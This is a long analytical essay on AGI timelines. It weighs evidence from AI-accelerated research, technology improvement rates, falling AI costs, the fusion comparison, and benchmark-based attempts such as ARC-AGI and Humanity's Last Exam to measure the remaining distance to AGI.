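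If the doubling is real and continues, it changes a forecast considerably. In Davidson's simplest calculation, ten years of research gave a 2.6% chance of AGI, and a 10% speed-up in all research raised this to 2.9%. If AI research alone runs at twice the old pace, the next ten years contain 20 trials, and the chance is 20 ÷ 389, or 5.1%. The estimate for longevity escape velocity stays at 2.6% unless AI also speeds up medicine. The 5.1% reflects only the faster pace. Someone who had expected AI to be of little use to researchers should also raise their estimate of how capable AI is.

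In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind this figure, and people supervised the work. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is as easy to hand over to AI as the first 26% was. But companies usually hand over the easiest work first, and staff told METR that AI was still mainly assisting people rather than contributing on its own.

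OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would have taken a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. This means the length of task they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. The trend METR found on benchmarks therefore also shows up in real work, at least for tasks that agents complete less than half the time.

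The agents' success rate varied widely by task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. They still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Agents are much less impressive at higher success rates. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark would be 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied. A company needs high success rates to let agents do its research unsupervised,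 so this is the best evidence that full automation is further away than the benchmarks suggest.

None of these measurements refutes Benson-Tilsen. METR and OpenAI measured how fast companies can do "whatever they're currently doing", which he explicitly set aside in 2025. The measurements show that Demski was right to expect AI to accelerate AI research. But they don't show that this research leads to AGI, so people who think the companies are on the right path should treat them as much stronger evidence that AGI is near than people who don't.

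### Whether AGI is already here

In *AGI is Here*, Gordon argued that AGI had already arrived. By February 2026, Gordon could give the models more programming work than a junior engineer could handle. When pressed for arguments, Gordon described the post as an attempt to express a sense of alarm rather than a rigorous case.

One commenter had been impressed the year before by how well Claude Opus 4 planned its work when coding, but then watched it get confused by almost anything else. They expected Opus 4.6 to have the same weakness outside code and mathematics, and thought abstract problems with poor feedback would be a better test than making a sandwich. Another commenter preferred to ask whether AI could do particular things, such as earn enough to pay for its own computing power, replace a junior office worker, or do AI research well enough for a leading company to hire it. In February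 they thought AI could do none of these, and gave the 12-hour time horizon as a reason. Claims that AGI is here usually rely on definitions that are easy to meet, so they don't settle when AI will pass tests like these.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI's progress on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, will carry over to open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on the two kinds of task. Part of the explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is hard to do when nobody can quickly tell whether the model has succeeded.

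METR's November update supports them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results were unsurprising, according to Newsroom America. The test-design result is a problem for Demski's argument in particular, because designing tests is part of AI research. Deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to check than running them.

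The chasm also affects how to add up the evidence in favour of near AGI. Proofs, time horizons and benchmark scores all come mostly from verifiable work, so they are not independent. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that AGI is near, a 30% chance that it is far because AI will excel only at verifiable work, and a 50% chance that it is far for other reasons. Suppose the results of 2026 had a probability of 0.6 if AGI is near, 0.5 if AI excels only at verifiable work, and 0.02 otherwise. Then:

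probability that AGI is near = 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.01) ≈ 43%

The results more than double the probability that AGI is near, but the chance that AI excels only at verifiable work rises almost as much, from 30% to 54%. Another famous proof would do little to distinguish these possibilities, but progress on open-ended work would do more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that METR's staff will find AI-designed tests useful within a year if AGI is near, and a 10% chance if it is far. If they find the tests useful, the probability that AGI is near rises from 43% to about 79%, and if they don't, it falls to about 29%.

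## Whether technologies advance together or each at its own pace

The argument from general progress works only if technologies advance more or less together, so that fast progress in batteries and medicine is a sign that AI is moving fast too. If each field advances at its own pace, the pace of technology as a whole is a poor guide to when AGI will come. Researchers have measured the pace of many fields and found enormous differences.

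### From candles to computer networks

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate how fast nearly every patented technology improves. They took about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 and sorted almost all of them into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same knowledge.

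Long records of performance exist for only about 30 technologies, so Singh and colleagues estimated the improvement rates of the others from patent citations. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents run through it. Among the 30 technologies, those with more central patents had improved faster. In earlier work, a similar measure correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

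The average domain improves by 19% a year, but more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201 of the 1,757 improve faster than computer chips, whose rate is 36.5%, and the 20 fastest all involve software. Small yearly differences add up quickly, because these are rates of exponential growth:

improvement after T years = e^(rate × T)

| Domain | Estimated yearly rate | Improvement in ten years |
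|---|---|---|
| Routing in computer networks | 113.9% | about 88,000 times |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 71 times |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 3.8 times |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 2 times |
| Candles | 2.8% | 1.3 times |

The largest figures are the least trustworthy. Hardly anyone has measured software performance over decades, so nobody can check whether network routing became 88,000 times better, or explain what that would mean. The general pattern is more believable because it resembles what people have found by tracking costs directly.

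Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year, that of transistors by 39%, solar panels by 10%, cars by 8% and milk by 2%. Costs also changed at very different rates within the energy industry. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar panels had their first practical use on a satellite two years later. By 2013 solar panels cost about 2,330 times less than in 1956, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive and coal cost about the same as in 1890.

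Farmer and Lafond then tested whether these trends last. They put themselves at a date in the past, worked out a trend from the previous six years of costs, and forecast the costs of the following years. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for the 53 technologies whose costs were clearly falling. The squared error grew with the number of years ahead, T, roughly in proportion to:

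T + T²/5

The typical forecast error at ten years is about five times the error at one year. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless. The forecasts did this well without any information about events in the industry, so a field's own record is a useful guide to its future.

Technologies could improve at different rates and still all speed up together, so none of this refutes the idea that they advance together. If research everywhere were accelerating, the rates should be rising, but Singh and colleagues describe each domain's rate as roughly constant over time. Computing may be an exception, since Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which it improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond modelled each technology's ups and downs separately, so their results don't rule out modest swings that many fields share.

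Singh and colleagues give some support to the idea that fields help each other. They think a domain's pace depends more on ideas from other technologies, and from science as a whole, than on the effort people put into the domain itself. The number of patents in a domain, a rough measure of that effort, explains only about 2% of the differences in pace. But some fields use outside ideas much better than others. Software engineers can improve one part of a program without redesigning the rest, because the parts barely affect each other, while people improving hammocks have fewer such opportunities.

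### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Improvement rates describe existing technologies, so forecasts of new inventions come closer to the question about AGI. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight people with experience in various sciences to grade the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale.

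Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate. Albright's summary, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), divides them into nine fields. About 80% were right in computing and communication, and 50% or less were right in every other field. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

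The economist John Kay reached a similar conclusion about the 1960s forecasts. Someone in 1966 who extended past trends in materials, transport, drugs and everyday life would have expected far more progress than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay suspects that this one extraordinary sector has misled people about how fast the world is changing. The argument from general progress may rest on the same mistake, because its usual examples are chips and phones.

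Muehlhauser gives reasons not to read too much into the grades. Many forecasts were vague, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each one was, and the computing forecasts may have been easier. Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident if, as Muehlhauser thinks, they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. Earlier forecasters also did poorly. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, and that technical experts did little better than anyone else.

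Computing's better record came largely from faster and cheaper versions of things that engineers already knew how to make. That limits how much the record supports people who expect AGI soon, though they can reasonably reply that AGI is a computing technology. Herbert Simon and Claude Shannon's failed predictions about thinking machines, made in the same decade, were also forecasts about computing.

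### Keeping up the pace

Even a steady trend can hide a growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Moore's law has held for about half a century, but with a growing number of researchers. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at similar rates for cancer and heart disease.

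Fisher and Severini explain that Kurzweil has an answer to findings like these. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and improves even faster. Bloom and colleagues tested a version of this idea on the whole American economy, where new industries should make up for old ones. They found that new industries had not done so. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

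Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat constant exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings a chip is over 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair objection to describing the decline as ideas becoming "harder to find", but keeping up the same percentage growth has still taken more and more researchers.

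All of these fields face the same difficulty, but they don't all add researchers at the same rate. On the simplest reading of the equation, if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, growth in chip density would have slowed from about 35% a year to about 2%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity fell so fast partly because so many people joined the field. Still, chips kept their pace because companies kept hiring researchers, and fields that nobody pays to expand tend to slow down. Forecasts of how fast a field will move should therefore consider who is funding it.

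AI could change this by doing research. If AI systems became good researchers in biology, materials and energy, those fields might all speed up at about the same time, and technologies would advance together more than they do now. But this would happen only after AI had become very capable. A general acceleration caused by AI would be good evidence that AGI was near, but the AI systems themselves would already have provided better evidence.

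### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The patents that Singh and colleagues studied end in 2015, before today's language models. For recent AI, the nearest equivalent to their rates comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how the group tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop.

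On average, the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the figures that Epoch AI used for comparison:

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for American homes | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold |
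| AI at a given test score | since 2023 | 13-fold |

A 13-fold fall means the price of AI halves about 3.7 times a year, whereas the price of computing halved about 0.6 times a year. If computing still gets cheaper at the old rate, it accounts for only about a sixth of the fall in the price of AI. The rest must come from things closer to AI, such as more efficient models and competition between AI companies. Cheaper chips, the best link between general progress and AGI, therefore explain little of this trend.

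The comparison is rough. As Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out, the computing figures end in 2001 and the electricity figures in 1973, while the detailed AI data begin in 2023. Developers may also train models to do well on these tests. The fall in AI prices slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% two years later. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall came from investors covering the companies' losses. Another expected the price of finished work, including the cost of paying people to check it, to fall much more slowly.

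Earlier estimates also varied a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) mentions one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. Even the lowest of these rates is faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, so it is fairly safe to conclude that AI is getting cheaper unusually quickly.

It is less clear what this means for AGI. A 725-fold drop in the cost of reaching a score doesn't raise the score. Cheaper AI lets developers run more copies for longer, which helps them find new methods, but we can't tell from falling prices whether the next ability is one year away or twenty.

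### Goals that stayed distant

Studies of improvement rates can only measure technologies that already exist. Nobody has built AGI under the more demanding definitions, so nobody can measure how fast its cost is falling. Singh and colleagues also left out some 11,000 domains with fewer than 100 patents each, and they acknowledge that these may include important emerging technologies. A new technology can therefore become important before it appears in the data.

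Progress in a field doesn't guarantee progress toward any particular goal in it. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) points out that airliners are no faster than they were 50 years ago, although engineers have improved aircraft in many other ways. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but flying on it cost too much for most people, and airlines went back to slower planes. The hydrogen economy that people expected 20 years ago hasn't arrived either.

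Commercial fusion has been a goal since the 1950s, but no power company sells electricity from it yet. Decades of general progress in computers, materials and lasers have helped fusion researchers, but have not been enough to make fusion commercial. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though far less than the facility used to run the lasers.

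The LessWrong argument that AGI is at least as far away as fusion depended on three advantages fusion seemed to have. Scientists understood the physics, they had a design that most of them expected to work, and governments were paying for it.

The first premise is still true. The laws of fusion are well known, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. But the premise supports the conclusion less than it seemed to. Knowing the physics lets researchers work out how hard fusion is and rule out designs that can't work, but it doesn't make the remaining designs easy to build. Even with this understanding, the post's author put commercial fusion at least 15 years away. AI developers, by contrast, have made much of their progress by training systems and seeing what they can do, without a theory that predicted the results.

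A reader disputed the second premise in the comments. The author thought about 99% of people who had studied fusion believed that a tokamak, which holds hot fuel in a ring of magnetic fields, could produce more energy than it consumed. The reader replied that there was no agreement that tokamaks would produce energy in a practically useful way, which is a harder test. AI developers now share a design too, since nearly all of them train large neural networks. They disagree about whether it leads to AGI, much as fusion researchers could disagree about whether a tokamak leads to a useful power station.

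The third premise no longer holds. The post compared AI with ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, whose total cost is usually estimated at around $20 billion or more. A commenter objected that ITER should be compared with everything AI researchers spent on hardware, not with the cost of training one model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that pays for serving customers, but at this rate one company spends as much as ITER's $20 billion in about six months.

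The author also gave ITER less than a 50% chance of producing net energy by its target date of 2035. ITER has since moved the fusion experiments that could do this to 2039.

The conclusion that AGI is no closer than fusion looks much weaker today. Another commenter had already given a reason to distrust this kind of comparison. Hitler planned a European railway with tracks three metres apart, about twice the standard width. It needed no dramatic new technology but was never built, whereas people did land on the moon, which took a great deal of new technology. Having a known method and a plan doesn't determine which project is finished first, and neither does general technological progress, which was available to all of these projects.

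### Different readings of the same history

Measurements like these could settle part of the argument about AGI, but Fisher and Severini doubt they can settle most of it. They studied the writings of "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and of "sceptics", who don't. They concluded that the two camps disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and less about the technology itself. They based this on their interpretation of the texts and didn't survey people about what would change their minds.

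They identify three questions that anyone taking a position has to answer. Can intelligence exist without biology, and would we recognise it? How far back should a forecaster look for trends? And will technology as a whole keep growing exponentially?

The long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis over S-curves shows how hard it is to predict when growth will level off. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long that will take. A curve that is still rising can't prove either of them wrong, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Modis once expected internet use to level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Modis was wrong about one technology, which doesn't show that Kurzweil is right about all of them.

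Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. If obstacles multiply faster than new ideas, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if ideas multiply faster, growth accelerates without limit. The research on chips fits the steady world, since each doubling was harder than the last and companies hired more people to achieve it. But the differences between fields suggest that one world may not describe every technology. Nuclear electricity could be in the first world, chips in the second, and AI, for a few years at least, in the third.

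Fisher and Severini think that anyone who says AGI is near has to argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. This is true of Kurzweil and of people who infer that AGI is near from the general pace of invention, but not of Abram Demski. His view requires today's training methods to keep working for a few years, and he could be right even if every other technology stagnated. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's doubts about those methods don't depend on a theory of technological history either. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and much of the best evidence on both sides of the dispute over training methods has appeared since.

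## Whether the remaining distance to AGI can be measured

The price of AI at a given test score is falling about 13-fold a year, but AGI could still be far off. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, complained in late 2024 that people picture AI either as a speedboat crossing a lake or as a rowboat whose owner has tired after a quick start. He preferred the image of a speedboat crossing the Pacific, where progress is fast but the distance is long. Predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing the remaining distance as well as the speed.

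Newman thinks we tend to underestimate the remaining distance to AGI. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It looks ready to win everything until someone notices that it has never tried a sport with an opponent or a teammate, and that it only carries out plans made in advance. Similarly, people test AI on the bar exam, which has right answers and needs no background, but seldom on practising law. One reader replied that some of Newman's examples show only a lack of access, and that an AI given an underperforming team's email and chat history might well work out what was wrong. That may be true, but we can't judge how much is missing by tasks that nobody has let an AI try.

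### Problems that grow as people solve them

*The AI Progress Paradox*, an earlier post by Newman on Second Thoughts, argues that people can't see the full size of some problems until they have solved part of them. Self-driving cars did well in a 2007 contest. By 2023 they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but Newman still judged them not ready for general use. Engineers couldn't discover the problems caused by windblown rubbish until the cars could stay in lane, or those caused by fire crews until the cars had driven far enough to meet some. Newman knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on them.

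Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers in a field know of 40 unsolved problems and solve 10 a year. They seem to be four years from finishing. If each year's work also uncovers six new problems, the list shrinks by only four a year and they need ten years. If it uncovers ten or more, the list never shrinks, even though they are solving problems as fast as before. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast people are finding new problems as well as how fast they are solving known ones.

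The list doesn't have to grow forever. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, although Newman's account made that look distant.

By August 2025 Newman could no longer say what AI lacked, writing in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, "I dunno what's missing, but something is". Newman compares AI to the films at a yearly computer graphics conference, where a torchlit adventurer looked real until the next year's film showed how hair should move. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since asked experts what AI lacks and listed eight limitations, with the evidence that would show progress on each. The list is useful for checking progress, but if Newman is right, it will grow as advances in AI reveal more limitations.

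### Water that is not yet boiling

Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* argued in 2021 that there was no trend to extrapolate, because experts would fiercely dispute any scale of AI capability. If AI had passed a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam some years later, and so on up to Nobel-worthy research, we could have extended the trend to predict the date. But AI beat the best chess players long before it could reliably tell dogs from cats. Karnofsky would also see one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor.

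Karnofsky instead proposed tracking something that underlies capability, such as the size and cost of AI models. Water at 150°F (66°C) shows no sign of bubbling, but if it was at 70°F a few minutes ago and you know that it boils at 212°F, you can estimate when it will start. Similarly, in January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19 and hardly any sense of emergency, but some people noticed how fast the case count was growing and correctly expected overflowing hospitals.

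Measuring the remaining distance to AGI requires a quantity that changes steadily and a known value at which AGI would be reached. We know the temperature at which water boils because people have boiled it, but nobody has built AGI under the more demanding definitions. Karnofsky relied most on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that took its thresholds from biology, such as the amount of computing a human brain does while growing up. These thresholds are estimates, and people can disagree about them by many orders of magnitude.

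Epoch AI now has something closer to the scale that Karnofsky lacked, an index that combines many benchmark results. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, a gain of about 11 points a year. At that rate, scores would reach 175 in the middle of 2027, 200 in late 2029, and 250 in 2034. The index does not show which of these scores would amount to AGI, or whether it covers the abilities that matter. METR's time horizons have the same problem, since nobody knows what length of task amounts to AGI.

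### Asking researchers how far they have come

The economist Robin Hanson tried a more direct method. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI. The most impressive demonstration there was a program that described short videos in sentences, 26.7% of which the judges considered true. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, without speeding up. The calculation is then simple:

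years left = years so far × (1 − fraction covered) ÷ fraction covered

A field that covered 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would need another 180 years at the same pace, and one that covered 5% would need another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He kept asking researchers until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects their answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Thore Husfeldt, the last to answer, said less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. Hanson sensibly asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that they wouldn't count only the parts that had gone well.

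Cardie's answer was one of the most optimistic, but it still implied that human-level language processing would arrive in about 2093. GPT-4 passed the bar exam ten years after she answered. Part of the explanation is that an average over 20 years hides recent acceleration. Nobody in the survey reported acceleration in 2012 or 2013, but four people did between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said it had begun only within the last few years.

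AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* lists the method's assumptions, including that AI will keep progressing at the average rate people have observed. Under these assumptions, the answers Hanson collected imply a wait of 372 years, while a larger 2016 survey of researchers implies 36 years.

Assuming a constant rate is a bigger assumption than it looks, because computing power was growing enormously. If AI researchers had 1,000 times as much of it at the end of the 20 years as at the start, another 372 years of the same growth would multiply it by about 10^56, far more than anyone could ever build. The experts' percentages more likely rise slowly at first and quickly at the end. If progress follows something that doubles every year, the 10% mark comes only about three years and four months before the finish, however long the first 10% took. Hanson's question could measure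 the remaining distance only if experts knew what 100% looks like and their percentages rose steadily with time or effort.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a score of 100% as AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability consists of narrower tasks, such as recalling a story after a delay or spotting what is wrong in a picture, and anyone can grade a model on them by hand.

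| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the breadth of this definition highly. The ten abilities come from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing how a model does. But the paper finds the definition unclear on whether a model qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

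People soon treated the total score as a measure of the distance to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, wrote that we were "already halfway to AGI" and that business-as-usual research would cover most of the remaining distance. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 95 in the second half of 2028, so the forecast is roughly what you get by assuming that every point is equally hard to gain.

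Whether 57 is more than halfway depends on how you combine the ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. A stricter average penalises the lowest scores more heavily. Fourati uses nearly the same figures, which total 58 for GPT-5. The last column below extends a straight line from the two scores, which Fourati does not do.

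| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% | late 2028 |
| Fourati's measure, averaged over lenient and strict methods | 7% | 24% | 2036 |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% | 2038 |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | never |

The two models are the same in every row. Even the 16% depends partly on a choice. A geometric mean is zero whenever one of the numbers is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with a tiny positive number. A different replacement would have given a different score.

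Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total score of 90% and a zero for memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* similarly describes the models of early 2026 as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others.

The total score could measure the distance to AGI only if somebody kept grading new models and the points stood for comparable amounts of work. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, though newer models would surely score higher. Long-term memory and speed are each worth ten points, but nobody knows whether long-term memory will take one year or thirty years to achieve.

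### A gap that keeps closing

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It designs the ARC-AGI tests to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, using puzzles that ordinary people solve easily and AI does not. In the first two tests, the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and works out the next case. The third consists of small games without instructions. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize published in October and November 2026.

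| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

By these numbers the gap has closed, but only for puzzles and games with fixed rules. The bottom two rows show that a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on the next. Inkling 2 Small scores close to the maximum on the first test and close to zero on the third.

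The scores also change too abruptly to measure the remaining distance. The record on ARC-AGI-3 was just under 8% in early July, and reading that as "92% still to go" would have proved wrong within eight weeks. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* made that mistake in 2025 with the first two tests, treating low scores on deliberately easy tests as a sign of how weak the models were. Fourati made a subtler version of the mistake by trusting the 24% for GPT-5 more because GPT-5 Pro had scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. By the same reasoning, today's models would be about 95% of the way to AGI.

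ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win, but GPT-6 Astra closed that gap too. A better measure might be how hard it is to invent the next test. If nobody could devise a task that ordinary people can do and AI can't, AI would be AGI by ARC Prize's definition. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, lasted for years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months. ARC Prize is now thinking about how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which most people couldn't do either. This may mean that people are running out of puzzles they can solve and AI can't, but running out wouldn't show that AI can do physical work or learn a job over months.

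### How a test wears out

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be hard for people too. More than 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions on over 100 subjects. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best model at its launch in early 2025, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields. The exam's makers thought a model might pass 50% by the end of 2025. The record was 48.4% in February 2026, so they were only slightly early. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

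The record has risen by about three points a month, and at that speed it will reach the experts' 90% in the spring of 2027. But the starting score of 8% didn't measure how far AI had come, because the makers had thrown out questions that the leading models of the day could already answer. Any model of that generation was bound to score badly. Scores on a test built this way start near zero and end near the top whether or not AGI is close. The makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October. Every question also has a short answer that a grader can check, so even a score of 90% wouldn't show how well AI does open-ended work.

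The Turing test has also stopped being a useful sign of AGI. It tests whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation, and for decades people treated success as strong evidence of AGI. In 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with a human picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Few people concluded from this that AGI had arrived.

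When AI systems score near the maximum on a test, that rules out the view that they would be stuck on it for decades, and anyone who held that view should change their forecast. But the test can't measure how much lies beyond its hardest question.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, predicted that people would dispute how near AGI is until it arrives. He cites a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable".

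Yudkowsky points out that even inventors often can't see their own breakthroughs coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because they are striking, and he acknowledges that plenty of people who said "50 years" were right. He claims that the people who were right and those who were wrong felt much the same at the time.

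Yudkowsky also gives a reason for the pattern Benson-Tilsen described, in which an AI success partly shows that the task was easier than people thought. We don't know in advance which impressive tasks have an easy solution, and AI masters those first. Deep Blue's win at chess in 1997 was such a case. AlphaGo's victories at Go in 2016 and 2017 were different, in Yudkowsky's view, because its methods were more general. But he saw no way to refute someone who said that Go had been easy.

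Nine years later, the part of the claim about evidence has held up well. People had named a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in advance, which made it about as close to an alarm as anyone could arrange, but they still disagreed about what it meant when it came. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that forecast timelines shortened sharply after the first reasoning models and lengthened again later the same year. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. Hours later the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts.

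Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment has held up less well. He expected people to feel free to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived, and only if the signs were blatant. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was already publicly suggesting 2026 or 2027 in 2024, and Demis Hassabis now says AGI is two to three years away. Either AGI is very near, or people felt free to make such forecasts earlier or on weaker signs than Yudkowsky expected.

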